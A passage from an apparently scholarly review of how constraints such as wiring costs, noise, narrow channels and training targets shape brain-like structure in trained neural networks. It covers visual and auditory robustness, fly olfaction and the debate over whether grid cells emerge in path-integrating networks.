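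Deep networks can also learn what each unit responds to. Margalit, Lee and colleagues, in *A Unifying Principle for the Functional Organization of Visual Cortex*, describe the first unified model to accurately predict the layout of several areas of the primate visual system. They placed the units of each layer on a simulated sheet of cortex and trained the network with an objective that rewards useful representations and a spatial term that rewards smooth patterns of response across the sheet. *A unified model of the structure and function of primate visual cortex*, a Stanford dissertation on such networks, describes the spatial term as keeping local populations of neurons correlated. Smoothness is a proxy for short wiring, because the spatial term does not penalize connections directly.

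*End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (Lu et al., 2023) goes further by dropping convolution. A convolutional layer repeats the same weights at every location, so its preferences can't vary gradually from one place to the next.

### Layout and features

Moving a network's units while keeping their connections changes the length of the wiring but not what the network computes. The similarity matrix and brain predictivity also stay the same, because neither uses the units' positions. Even a small wiring penalty can therefore determine the arrangement without affecting the representation. In a similar approach, researchers trained an ordinary image network and then arranged its late-stage features smoothly on a sheet. Face and scene regions appeared on the sheet, even though the features were unchanged from the image training.

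Mixed selectivity is a less clear case. Suppose one unit encodes the goal g and another the choice c. If two units instead encode (g + c)/√2 and (g − c)/√2, both are mixed, but the distances between all pairs of inputs stay the same, and weighted sums can recover g and c exactly. A wiring cost that leads to this kind of linear mixing changes what single units respond to, but not the similarity matrix. Nonlinear mixing could change the matrix.

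Penalizing wiring or distance during training can also change a network's features, because it changes the weights. *Beyond topography*, a 2025 paper on convolutional networks, concludes that topographic penalties improve robustness and reshape representations. *TopoNets* (2025) reports that a brain-like layout has functional advantages, including lower-dimensional representations. Its spatial loss, inspired by synaptic pruning in the brain, also works in language models. Other researchers use wiring penalties to make networks easier to interpret.

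The TopoNets image models classified photographs more accurately and predicted brain data better than earlier topographic models with similar maps. The form of the earlier models' spatial loss may therefore have caused some of their drop in accuracy. But comparing topographic models with each other cannot show that the map itself improves brain predictions. Testing that would require training the same network with and without the spatial loss and comparing the two versions at matched accuracy.

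## Networks trained with noise or a narrow channel

Noise and narrow channels affect a network's representation more directly than a wiring penalty does, because they limit its signals. A wiring penalty can rearrange the network's units without changing what they encode. Researchers have tested noise and narrow channels in networks that recognise photographs, spoken words or odours.

### Why noise changes what a network learns

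Suppose two inputs produce responses a distance d apart, and noise with standard deviation σ blurs each response equally in every direction. A system that assigns each noisy response to the nearer of the two noise-free responses will confuse the inputs 16% of the time if d is 2σ, and 2.3% of the time if d is 4σ. Without noise it would never confuse them, however small d was, so increasing d would not reduce errors. With noise, training reduces errors by pushing apart the responses to inputs that the task distinguishes.

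A network can also do this by raising its activity. Doubling the weights before the noise doubles d and leaves σ unchanged. Noise of a fixed size therefore constrains the network only if something else limits its activity, such as a penalty on energy use or weights that training cannot adjust.

Noise also affects the weights that come after it. If a later unit adds up noisy inputs h with weights w, and its target is y, its average squared error is

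(w·h − y)² + σ² Σ wᵢ²

The second term works like a penalty on large weights, so noise discourages large weights that cancel each other, as the penalty did in the energy-saving networks. If two inputs carry the same signal, weights of 3 and −2 reproduce it as well as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but noise adds 26 times as much squared error for the first pair. Someone who can shift each input by up to 0.1 in either direction can change the output by 0.5 with the first pair and by 0.1 with the second. Training with noise therefore makes the network respond less to small changes, including deliberate ones that would almost never occur by chance. The same holds approximately in a network with several layers, where the slope of the output replaces the weights.

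### A model of the visual cortex at the front of a network

Image networks are very sensitive to deliberate changes in their input. An attacker who knows a network's weights can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then shift every pixel slightly in that direction. The resulting adversarial image looks unchanged to a person, but the network mislabels it. Many researchers regard this as evidence that networks represent images differently than people do.

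Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, compared convolutional networks with recordings from primates and found that networks with a layer that better matched the primary visual cortex were also harder to fool. They then built VOneNets, which begin with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex. This model combines oriented filters, the response rules of two types of cortical cell, and random variation like that of real neurons. The rest of the network learns to label photographs in the usual way.

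VOneNets kept high accuracy on clean photographs. On a benchmark that combined adversarial attacks with common image corruptions, they outperformed the ordinary networks they were based on by 18%, and the best existing defences by 3%. All components of the front end contributed to the gain, and noise was particularly effective. Adding noise to ordinary learned filters instead gave less protection, so noise alone did not account for the full effect.

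Noise was not necessary for robustness either. In adversarial training, engineers alter images to fool the network throughout its training and teach it to label them correctly, which makes it robust without internal noise. Dapello and colleagues also found that this makes the network's representations more like those of the primary visual cortex. Adversarial training changes p, the distribution of training images, whereas a VOneNet changes σ. A researcher who saw only a robust network with a cortex-like layer could not tell which method had produced it. The altered images are not a natural environment, however, because they are designed for the particular network in training.

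These experiments can show how noise affects a network that already has cortex-like filters, but not whether noise produces such filters, because the front end was fixed from the start. The noisy and ordinary networks also used the same photographs, so the experiments don't show whether noise would have the same effect in a different visual environment.

### How noise hides small changes

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) examined how the noisy networks resist attack. Each image gives one point in the space of a layer's activity, and slightly altered versions of the image, or repeated presentations with different noise, give a cloud of points around it. The researchers measured how wide these clouds were and how many of them a linear rule could separate.

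One study compared an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and two VOneNets with different kinds of noise. It altered each of 100 photographs in many slightly different ways and measured the cloud of responses that each photograph's versions produced in every layer. The clouds stayed about the same width from layer to layer in the adversarially trained network, but widened in the VOneNets and the ordinary network. Noise and adversarial training gave similar protection against adversarial attacks, but by different means.

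In the VOneNets, the responses to altered images fell within the range of responses that noise alone produced for the clean image. The later layers had learned to give every response in that range the same label, so they gave a slightly altered image the same label as the clean one. To test for this overlap, Dapello and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish responses to clean images from responses to altered ones. The classifier failed more often when the attack was weaker.

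More noise hides larger alterations but also blurs the differences between classes. Suppose the average responses to two classes are 6 units apart and an attack shifts a response by 1 unit. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a classifier trying to tell clean responses from altered ones makes 62% as many errors as it would by guessing, and the network confuses the two classes 0.13% of the time. With a standard deviation of 3, those figures rise to 87% and 16%. Dapello and colleagues found this trade-off in a small network trained on CIFAR-10. As they increased the noise, accuracy on clean images fell, while accuracy under attack rose or fell depending on the noise level and the strength of the attack.

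They found a similar pattern in hearing. They trained networks to recognise which of 793 words occurred in the middle of a two-second recording, and added noise to the output of a fixed model of the inner ear. An intermediate amount of noise gave the best accuracy under adversarial attack, only slightly below that of an adversarially trained network. Based on this robustness, they suggest that the noisy network had learned a more human-like representation, but the hearing experiments did not compare the network's activity with brain recordings.

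### Whether noise only makes the attack harder to compute

The attacker calculates the slope of the error to choose how to change each pixel. If the network's responses are random, the result differs each time, and a single result may be mostly noise. The attack can then fail even though another change, just as small, would fool the network. Researchers call this gradient masking, and several proposed defences have turned out to rely on it.

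One remedy is to spend more computing time on the attack by averaging the slope over several noise samples at each step. Dapello and colleagues did this, using eight samples for the hearing networks, which reduces the random error in the slope by a factor of about 2.8. This makes the attack stronger, but more samples might strengthen it further.

In a more informative test, they trained a network with noise and switched the noise off before attacking it. Without noise, the network gives the same response to a given input every time, so randomness cannot obstruct the attacker's calculation. The hearing network was still much more robust than one trained without noise, and the 2020 study had found the same for VOneNets. Much of the benefit must therefore come from the learned weights. With the noise off, the hearing network's responses to altered sounds also had a similar geometry to those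 of the adversarially trained network, as the flattening effect predicts.

Leaving the noise on during the attack gave further protection, which Dapello and colleagues attribute to the overlap between clean and altered responses. Gradient masking could still partly explain this part of the benefit, because the averaged slope remains an estimate.

Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) later extended the fixed front end in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. They added a model of the processing that happens before signals reach the cortex, to make networks more robust to common corruptions.

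### A narrow stage between the eye and the brain

The centre-surround cells of the retina and the edge detectors of the primary visual cortex receive input from the same scenes, so the environment alone cannot explain why they differ. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) proposed in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex* that they differ because the optic nerve has far fewer fibres than the cortex has neurons.

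The researchers trained convolutional networks to name the object in grey-scale CIFAR-10 photographs. Two layers modelled the retina, and zero to four more convolutional layers modelled the visual cortex. Most layers had 32 channels, each applying one filter across the whole image. They varied the number of channels at the output of the retina and trained ten networks of each design.

With 32 channels at the retinal output, most of its filters were oriented. With four, two or one, they were centre-surround, and the next layer developed oriented filters. To measure orientation, Lindsey and colleagues divided each unit's response to a bar at its preferred angle by its response to a bar at right angles to that. A perfectly circular filter scores 1. In networks with one channel, the retinal output averaged 1.56 and the next layer 3.05. Filters made of random noise averaged 1.97, so the retinal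 filters were, on average, rounder than random ones.

This is probably because one channel has only one unit for each place in the image. If the filter responded only to vertical edges, the later layers would receive no information about horizontal ones. A circular filter responds to edges at any angle. A layer with 32 channels can have separate filters for different angles.

A convolutional channel is comparable to a type of ganglion cell, so reducing the number of channels limits both the number of cells and the number of types. To separate these limits, Lindsey and colleagues trained a version in which every unit had its own filter. Centre-surround filters still appeared, and the units formed two groups, one responding to light spots and one to dark spots, as in real retinas. They also added a second narrow layer to represent the relay in the thalamus. It developed centre-surround filters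 too, and oriented filters appeared only in the wide layer after it.

With one channel, the bottleneck at the retinal output had as many units as the image had pixels, so it was narrow only compared with the layers on either side. In this respect the model resembles the fovea more than the rest of the human retina, where many receptors share each fibre. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the crucial factor is the expansion after the bottleneck, which is also large in the brain.

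These networks therefore developed centre-surround filters when they had a narrow stage followed by at least one wide convolutional layer. Without that wide layer, the retinal filters varied between training runs and were hard to interpret. Networks of this design without a narrow stage did not develop centre-surround filters. Karklin and Simoncelli, however, had obtained such filters without a narrow stage, using noise and a penalty on firing. Lindsey and colleagues tried to reproduce this by adding noise to the images and penalising the activity of the retinal layers, but the filters remained oriented at every setting that still allowed the network to do the task.

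The two studies differ in many ways, including the objective. Karklin and Simoncelli's model was optimized to preserve information about the image, whereas these networks were trained to classify objects. A constraint that is sufficient to produce a filter under one objective may not be under another, and more than one constraint can produce the same filter.

Lindsey and colleagues used the same photographs for every network, so a difference in the environment could not have caused the change. For the same reason, they did not test whether the filters depend on natural images. The narrow networks were less accurate than the wide ones, so width and accuracy changed together.

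### The size of the network after the narrow stage

The retinal output also depended on the number of cortical layers. With few layers, the retinal units responded to the image in a strongly nonlinear way, and a linear classifier could separate the object classes fairly well from their activity. With more layers, the retinal response became almost linear and retained more information about the image. In the deepest networks with one channel, a linear model of the image explained 90% of the variance in the retinal response.

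Lindsey and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which a small brain benefits if the eye has already extracted the relevant information, whereas a large brain can extract it itself and benefits more from a faithful copy of the image. They point out that the most common ganglion cell in the mouse retina appears to detect predators overhead, while the most common one in primates responds almost linearly to small spots.

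Mice and primates also differ in their environments and in what they look for, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of brain size. Slapik (2025) makes this point in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity* and tests depth alone, using networks trained on the same photographs. He trained ten networks at each depth from two to five layers, none with a narrow stage. The first layer of the two-layer networks had more selective units than that of the deeper networks, and a linear classifier identified object classes from it more accurately. A nonlinear classifier was more accurate on the first layer of the deeper networks.

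Slapik also found that selectivity for particular classes increased with the number of filters in the first layer and decreased with the number of classes the network had to recognise. The first layer therefore depends on the task as well as on the available resources. His deeper networks reached about 60% accuracy on new images, against 55% for the shallow ones, so depth and accuracy were again partly confounded.

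### Networks that learn to smell

The fly's sense of smell gives a more detailed comparison because neuroscientists have mapped its wiring. Each sensory neuron carries one of about 50 types of odour receptor. All neurons of the same type send signals to one meeting point, a glomerulus, and most projection neurons collect signals from a single glomerulus. The projection neurons then send signals to a much larger group of Kenyon cells, each of which receives input from only about 4 to 10 of them, with no obvious pattern. Mice have a similar arrangement, although their receptors come from a different gene family and some 500 million years of evolution separate them from flies.

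Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving the olfactory system with machine learning*, tested whether training would produce the same wiring. Their network had 50 receptor types, 500 sensory neurons, 50 projection neurons and 2,500 Kenyon cells. Each layer began fully connected to the next, with random connection strengths. They trained the network to sort a million odours, each a random pattern of receptor activity, into 100 classes. After training, it was right about 75% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

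The trained network matched the fly in several respects. Each sensory neuron ended up with essentially one receptor type, and each projection neuron collected signals from about ten sensory neurons of the same type. Kenyon cells kept between 3 and 7 strong inputs on average, compared with about 6 in the fly's wiring map. Wang and colleagues then varied the network and the odours to see which features mattered for the glomeruli.

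| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Connections to projection neurons may be negative | Glomeruli largely disappear, accuracy stays the same |
| More or less noise in the input | No change in the wiring |
| Correlated receptor responses | No change in the wiring |
| Far fewer Kenyon cells | Projection neurons mix receptor types, accuracy falls |
| Fewer than 50 projection neurons | Projection neurons mix receptor types, accuracy falls |
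| More than 50 projection neurons | The extra ones mix types but contribute little |

The most important constraint was on the sign of the connections. These connections are excitatory in the fly, so the model allowed only weights of zero or more. Wang and colleagues explain the effect by the value of keeping projection neurons uncorrelated, which lets the Kenyon cells represent odours in more dimensions. If receptor types respond independently and with equal variance, the covariance of two projection neurons is proportional to

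Σᵣ w₁ᵣ w₂ᵣ

where w₁ᵣ and w₂ᵣ are their weights from receptor type r. When weights can't be negative, the sum is zero only if the two neurons share no receptor type. Fifty neurons that together cover 50 types must then take one type each. With negative weights, they can share types and remain uncorrelated. Weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1) give 1 − 1 = 0.

Neuroscientists had suggested that glomeruli exist to average out noise, but in these networks glomeruli did not depend on noise. They required both the sign constraint and enough projection neurons and Kenyon cells. The explanation may be incomplete because it assumes independent receptors, but glomeruli appeared even when receptor responses were correlated.

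Sparse wiring developed without a penalty on wiring. Wang and colleagues removed very weak connections during training, but Kenyon cells developed few strong inputs even without this step. The number of inputs depended on the task, and grew much more slowly with the number of receptor types when the network had to keep learning new odour classes. For a mouse, which has about 1,000 receptor types, the predicted number of inputs per cell is about 106 with the original task and about 7 with continued learning. Estimates from real mice range from 40 to 100.

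Unlike the optic nerve in Lindsey and colleagues' model, the narrow stage in this network can also arise from training without being built in. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 2,500 units without fixing how many it used at each of three steps. Signals went from 500 units to about 50 and then to nearly all 2,500. The width of the narrow stage matched the number of receptor types, which is a property of the input. In a version with four steps, the network mostly copied the signals of the narrow stage to a similar set of about 100 units before expanding them.

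The researchers also changed the task and the odours together. Some odours now had an inborn meaning, attractive or aversive, and each of these strongly activated one particular receptor type. When the network had to report this meaning as well as the class, its last layer split into two groups. One resembled the Kenyon cells. The other resembled neurons in the lateral horn, which control a fly's inborn responses, and its units usually had a single strong input. Silencing the first group mainly impaired reporting the class, and silencing the second mainly impaired reporting the meaning. The split did not occur if no receptor type responded especially strongly to the meaningful odours. With the same layers and sign constraint, the input statistics therefore determined whether the second pathway appeared.

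These odours were still artificial, and their statistics came from a simple random rule, apart from the correlated receptors, the meaningful odours and a set with varying concentrations. Real odours have a structure that researchers are only beginning to describe. *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations* (Qian, Wei and colleagues, 2023) analysed a network trained to predict how molecules smell to people, and found that its representation could also predict the responses of odour receptors and neurons. The paper relates the organisation of this representation to metabolism, meaning the chemical reactions of living things rather than the brain's energy use. Training Wang and colleagues' network on odours with this structure would test whether its wiring depends on the simple random inputs.

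## Grid cells and the choice of constraints after the fact

In most of the experiments described so far, the modellers already knew which brain structure they hoped to reproduce when they chose a network's constraints. The effect of this knowledge has been most disputed for grid cells.

### Grid cells and path integration

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that exchanges signals with the hippocampus. Each one fires at many places in a room, and these places form a lattice of equilateral triangles. The lattice is called hexagonal because each place has six nearest neighbours. Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire at one or several places with no regular spacing. An empty room has no repeating triangular pattern, so the lattice cannot be a copy of one in the environment.

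Grid cells form groups called modules. The lattices of cells in a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. The spacing grows by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5 from one module to the next.

Many theorists think that this arrangement serves path integration, keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. If the animal takes a step north while one cell is active, the next active cell in the module is the one whose lattice is shifted one step north. This holds at every place where the first cell fires, so the same connections work all over the room. The experimental evidence is less firm. Removing one type of receptor from this part of the brain in mice disrupted their grid cells and made them worse at path integration. But a reviewer of Dorrell and Whittington's *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* objects that path integration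 is hard to isolate in rodents and that the result has other possible explanations.

### Grid-like units in trained navigators

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks of 100 units to path integrate, which meant computing a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction at each step. Every unit was noisy, and the loss penalized large weights and also squared activity, a penalty they called a metabolic cost. Some units became active at regularly spaced places. Others became active along a wall or in parallel bands, like some cells in the entorhinal cortex.

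The lattice in Cueva and Wei's networks was rectangular in square arenas and closer to triangular in hexagonal and triangular ones, whereas rats have triangular lattices even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei pointed out that laboratory rats have probably experienced spaces of several shapes, and suggested recording from rats raised in a single square enclosure. Square lattices in those rats would be evidence that environment statistics help determine the pattern.

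In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal grid-like units in a more complex network trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells. These units were in a layer after the recurrent one, where dropout silenced half of them at random during training. Other researchers later found that the units scored no higher than smoothed random noise on the grid score, a standard measure of hexagonal symmetry.

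### How the training target produces a lattice

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues proposed an explanation of when such patterns appear in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) and developed it further in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). In their networks, the readout (the set of outputs that training requires) is again a population of simulated place cells. They found that the place cells needed a centre-surround shape, with activity at the preferred place and suppression around it, and that the network's own units had to be kept from having negative activity.

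Three kinds of network all learned square lattices with broad place cells and no surround. Adding the surround gave irregular patterns, and also requiring non-negative activity gave hexagonal lattices. One of the three was a single-layer network that received place-cell activity and did no path integration.

The surround matters because the network can reproduce only the strongest patterns in its targets. Any map of activity across a room is a sum of waves of different frequencies. If the target is a plain Gaussian bump, the strongest component has a frequency of zero, which is uniform activity. Subtracting a wider bump with the same total volume removes this component. The strength of a wave with frequency k is then proportional to

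exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − exp(−σ_I²k²/2)

where σ_E is the width of the central bump and σ_I that of the surround. This is greatest at

k² = 2 ln(σ_I²/σ_E²) / (σ_I² − σ_E²)

With place cell widths of 12 and 24 cm, the strongest wave repeats every 78 cm. Doubling both widths doubles that distance, so the modeller's choice of widths sets the grid spacing.

Waves with this frequency are equally strong in every direction, and different combinations of them reproduce the targets equally well. Two waves at right angles make a square lattice, and three waves at 60° to one another make a hexagonal one. If each wave has a height of 1, the square pattern ranges from −2 to 2 and the hexagonal one from −1.5 to 3. When the hexagonal pattern is scaled to the same variance as the square one, its lowest point is about −1.2, so a penalty on negative activity favours the hexagonal lattice.

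Non-negative activity is an uncontroversial constraint because a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero times a second. The surround of the simulated place cells is instead part of the objective. Real place cells are not known to have such a surround, so the modeller has little biological reason to choose it.

### A sweep of 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often networks that learn to path integrate also develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, activation function, training algorithm, targets and several other settings. A network succeeded at path integration if its average error was below 10 cm in an arena 2.2 m wide. It counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

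Most of the networks learned to path integrate, but fewer than 10% of those that did had possible grid units. Whether these units appeared depended mainly on the target.

| Target | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates, or distance and angle | None |
| Gaussian place cells | Almost none |
| Place cells with a surround, both bumps of equal height | None |
| Place cells with a surround, heights tuned to the range the theory allows | One run in 1,086 did as well as the next row |
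| Place cells with a surround, both bumps scaled to the same total | Often, if the width is right |
| The same, with varied widths and several fields per cell | None |

The fifth row is the "difference of softmaxes", which divides each bump by its sum over all the place cells. Schaeffer and colleagues found that three earlier papers described bumps of equal height, but the code for those papers used the difference of softmaxes. If the bumps are equally high, a surround twice as wide as the centre has four times its volume in two dimensions. Uniform activity is then again the strongest component, and no lattice should form.

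The successful run in the fourth row had a centre 3.57 times as high as the surround, close to the ratio of 4 that would balance the volumes in an unbounded arena. Two other runs with the same settings but different random starting weights failed. Even the difference of softmaxes was sensitive to width. According to the researchers' summary, a width of 12 cm worked well but 11 and 13 cm did not.

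The last row shows results for a more realistic set of place cells, with about four fields each on average and field widths from 6 cm to 1 m. Path integration remained as accurate, but the grid cells disappeared. When grid cells appeared, nearly every network had one module, and its spacing varied with the width of the target.

An earlier preprint, *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020), found that training details also mattered. Li, Deng and Wang tried high and low learning rates with strict and loose limits on the size of each training step. Only a low rate with a strict limit gave hexagonal lattices. Despite their title, they concluded that hexagonal grids still required manual tuning.

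The 10% figure depends on which settings the researchers included, so it does not estimate how often nature would produce grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had already worked, which probably raised the figure. The sweep is better evidence against the narrower claim that learning to path integrate is enough by itself to produce grid cells.

### The reply and the rebuttal

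The reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), argued that the sweep agreed with existing theory, because grid cells appeared reliably where the theory predicted them and were absent where it predicted none. On this view, the many failures with Gaussian or coordinate targets are not evidence that the grid-cell result is fragile.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that this conceded their main point, because a theory of which targets have a strong wave in them is not a theory of path integration. They also disputed the claim of reliability. By their account, the reply had found the difference of softmaxes to be robust over widths from 11 to 13 cm, using networks of 4,096 units instead of 1,024. They repeated their sweep from 8 to 20 cm with the larger networks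 and still found that grid cells depended strongly on the width.

The replying group had also released code in which Gaussian targets produced square lattices. The code used a different architecture, in which dropout silenced half of the grid-like units. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout or changed the learning rate or training algorithm, the lattices disappeared but path integration remained accurate. They also found that non-negative activity produced square lattices as well as hexagonal ones, although the theory predicts that it should favour hexagonal ones.

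Both sides therefore agree that whether a lattice forms depends largely on the targets. The evidence supports Schaeffer and colleagues' view that path integration alone does not produce one, since the single-layer network in Sorscher and colleagues' experiments learned hexagonal lattices without path integration. The 2023 paper is inconsistent on this point. One of its highlights mentions only path integration and non-negative firing, while the short description beside it also calls centre-surround outputs essential.

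Without path integration, models of this kind produce lattices in two orientations, 30° apart, a mix not seen in real modules. Training the network to path integrate as well aligns the lattices. The task can thus explain why grid cells in a module share an orientation, even if it does not explain why their firing fields form a lattice.

### Starting from stated principles

Several groups have since tried to obtain grid cells without simulated place cells as targets. William Dorrell and colleagues (2023) required that each movement d change the population's activity g in the same way wherever the animal is:

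g(x + d) = W(d) g(x)

Here W(d) is the matrix of weights for a movement d. Two units with activities cos(kx) and sin(kx) meet this condition because a movement of d rotates the pair by an angle kd from any starting position. Each wave requires two units, so a small population can contain only a few waves. A sharp bump, like the field of a place cell, is a sum of many waves, so it requires many units.

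Dorrell and colleagues also required non-negative, limited activity and rewarded the code for making positions distinguishable. They compared two forms of this reward. A linear one keeps rewarding the code for separating positions that are already far apart in its activity, and a nonlinear one stops once they are far enough apart. With few neurons, the best codes were:

| | Linear reward | Nonlinear reward |
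|---|---|---|
| Without path integration | Place cells | Cells with several irregular fields |
| With path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |

Place cells were best in all four cases when there were more neurons than positions. In this theory, grid cells therefore require path integration and a shortage of neurons, and several modules require a particular form of reward. Researchers can learn what each factor contributes by changing one at a time, but not from a single successful network.

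Another approach requires steps of equal length to change the population's activity by equal amounts, whatever their direction. Dehong Xu and colleagues achieved this first by adding a term to the loss, and later by rescaling the velocity input, a method they called conformal normalisation. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in the first version, Gaussian targets gave lattices only when the loss included the added term.

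The requirement favours hexagonal lattices only slightly. For very small steps, square and hexagonal lattices both satisfy it exactly. For a step as long as one radian of a wave's phase, the squared change in activity varies with direction by about 4% in the square lattice and 0.04% in the hexagonal one.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Fiete and other colleagues trained a network with a self-supervised method, using general requirements on its activity instead of targets to copy. Different positions had to produce different activity, equal steps had to produce equal changes, and a further loss limited the network's capacity. The network developed several modules of aligned grid cells. But some of these requirements resemble a list that Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed in 2022, after theorists had worked out what made the known grid code efficient. The method therefore needs no tuned target, but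 it still draws on prior knowledge of the grid code.

The principle of isomorphism, proposed in 2025, requires changes in a grid population's activity to combine in the same way as movements in space. Going north and then east leads to the same place as going east and then north, so the corresponding changes in activity must also give the same result in either order. For a module with bounded activity, the possible states then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Recordings had already shown this shape by 2022. A square lattice also gives a torus, so a further condition is needed to get a hexagonal one.

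### From 58 grid units to three

Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a network without place-cell targets to predict the next sensory observation from incomplete, noisy observations and signals of its own movement. Of its 2,048 units, 80% could send only excitatory signals and 20% only inhibitory ones, in keeping with Dale's law, which neurons generally follow. The researchers also added noise that increased with activity and fixed each unit's bias, a constant added to its input, at zero.

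The trained network had 58 grid-like and 307 place-like units. Without Dale's law, the number of grid-like units among those that received no direct input fell from 58 to 3. When the network could learn its biases, none of these units were grid-like, although place-like units remained. Grid-like units still appeared when the network received no movement signal, because it could infer its movement from successive observations.

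The fall from 58 to 3 grid-like units may overstate the effect of Dale's law. Across ten networks with the full set of constraints and different random seeds, Wang and colleagues found an average of 30.0 grid-like units with a standard deviation of 19.2. The main network's 58 is about 1.5 standard deviations above that average, and 3 is about 1.4 below it. Comparing several networks with and without Dale's law would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

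The number of grid-like units also depends heavily on the threshold. Wang and colleagues used a grid score of 0.3 for these figures, and lowering it to 0.1 raised the number to 542. They used the lower threshold to assess networks trained at 1,000 combinations of noise, decay rate and masked input. Grid-like patterns were more common with more noise and did not appear when too much of the input was masked.

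Dale's law has strong independent support, which the centre-surround target lacks. The case for fixing the biases at zero is weaker than for Dale's law. Wang and colleagues argue that a learnable bias has no clear biological counterpart, but they also argue that it would let the network suppress activity without inhibition. They introduced these ingredients after a simpler combination of earlier models failed to produce grid cells.

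### When the answer is known beforehand

Suppose a modeller can try 20 combinations of constraints and targets, and each has a 10% chance of producing the known pattern for reasons unrelated to the brain. If the trials are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. Finding the pattern in a single trial would raise the odds of the chosen explanation over a wrong one by a factor of up to ten. Finding it after searching all 20 would raise them by a factor of at most about 1.1. A reader who sees only the successful combination cannot tell which factor applies.

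Different objectives can have the same best solution, so reproducing a brain structure does not identify the brain's objective. One objective can also have several solutions, and a network may reach a different one from the brain. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that matching single neurons usually requires further assumptions about the biological system. This is a reason to add constraints, but adding them also gives a modeller more combinations to try. Efficient coding has a separate problem, which is that signal and noise cannot be told apart even in a perfectly measured filter.

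A reviewer of Dorrell and Whittington's paper argues that modellers can legitimately use a normative model to test a proposed function when the constraints are known, or to identify the constraints when the function is known. The reviewer warns that searching for both at once encourages modellers to adjust the parameters until grid cells appear. Dorrell and Whittington disagree with this division. They regard a theory as the whole procedure, including the parameters, and see no harm in a theory that works only in a narrow range if it remains useful.

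Their position on tuning is reasonable, since evolution could have tuned the same parameters. But the theory then predicts that the brain's own parameters lie within the narrow range, which has to be tested by measuring them. For the centre-surround place cells, existing measurements count against the theory.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to report every setting tried, including the failures. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the results of all five grid-cell papers they examined depended on details that the papers' main claims did not emphasise. Dorrell and Whittington also recommend parameter sweeps, and the 2026 model, which was swept across 1,000 settings, is an example. A sweep helps most when researchers fix the threshold for success beforehand, because the same network can have 58 or 542 grid units depending on the threshold.

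Modellers can also set the strength of a constraint from measurements, which leaves less to adjust. This seems to be rare in grid-cell models. The closest example above is the 80% share of excitatory units, which matches typical proportions in the cortex. The strengths of the penalties on activity and weights are usually free parameters. Researchers have estimated energy budgets for the cortex, but converting them into a penalty strength also requires knowing how much an error in position would harm the animal.

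Another remedy is to predict data that played no part in choosing the model. In hand-built "continuous attractor" models of grid cells, nearby cells excite one another and more distant ones inhibit one another. These models predicted that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relationship across environments and during sleep, and recordings confirmed it.

In some trained networks, the units that path integrate have band-like patterns, and the network can still path integrate without its grid cells. This is hard to reconcile with the view that grid cells do the integrating in the brain. Wang and colleagues predict that when a wall between two rooms is removed, place fields will stay where they are while the grids merge into one.

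A high brain predictivity score is weaker evidence than it may appear. Networks trained on the tuned target predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as other mice did, although they had few grid cells and a single module. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that when a network's activity varies in more dimensions, the fitted linear map has more independent signals to combine. In their preliminary comparison, networks with higher-dimensional activity had higher scores.

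Statistical tests of optimality address a different question, whether a neural system is closer to the best solution than chance would make it. Wiktor Młynarski and colleagues (2021) turned a normative theory into a probability distribution over a system's possible parameters θ:

P(θ) ∝ exp(β U(θ))

U(θ) measures how well the parameters achieve the proposed objective. If β is zero, all parameters are equally likely, and as β grows, the distribution concentrates on those with the highest U. Researchers can estimate β from data and compare it with zero to measure how optimal the parameters are.

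Suppose 10% of possible settings are good (U = 1), the rest are poor (U = 0), and 8 of 10 recorded neurons have good settings. The best estimate of β is ln 36, or about 3.6, which makes the data about 800,000 times as probable as β = 0 does. If 50% of possible settings were good, the best estimate would make the same data only about 7 times as probable as β = 0 does. Like the success rate in a sweep, the conclusion depends on which settings the researcher considers possible.

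The test also does not correct for a search over objectives. If a modeller tries ten unrelated objectives and accepts any that passes at a 3% level, the probability that at least one passes by chance is 26%. The grid-cell studies above did not rely on such tests. Sorscher et al. and Schaeffer et al. compared grid scores with those of smoothed noise. This comparison tests whether a pattern is a lattice but not whether the lattice is optimal.

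## Studies that vary architecture, objective and training data separately

Researchers who study object recognition use much larger networks than grid-cell modellers do. They change a network's architecture, objective or training data while holding the other two fixed, and compare how well the resulting networks' activity predicts the brain's.

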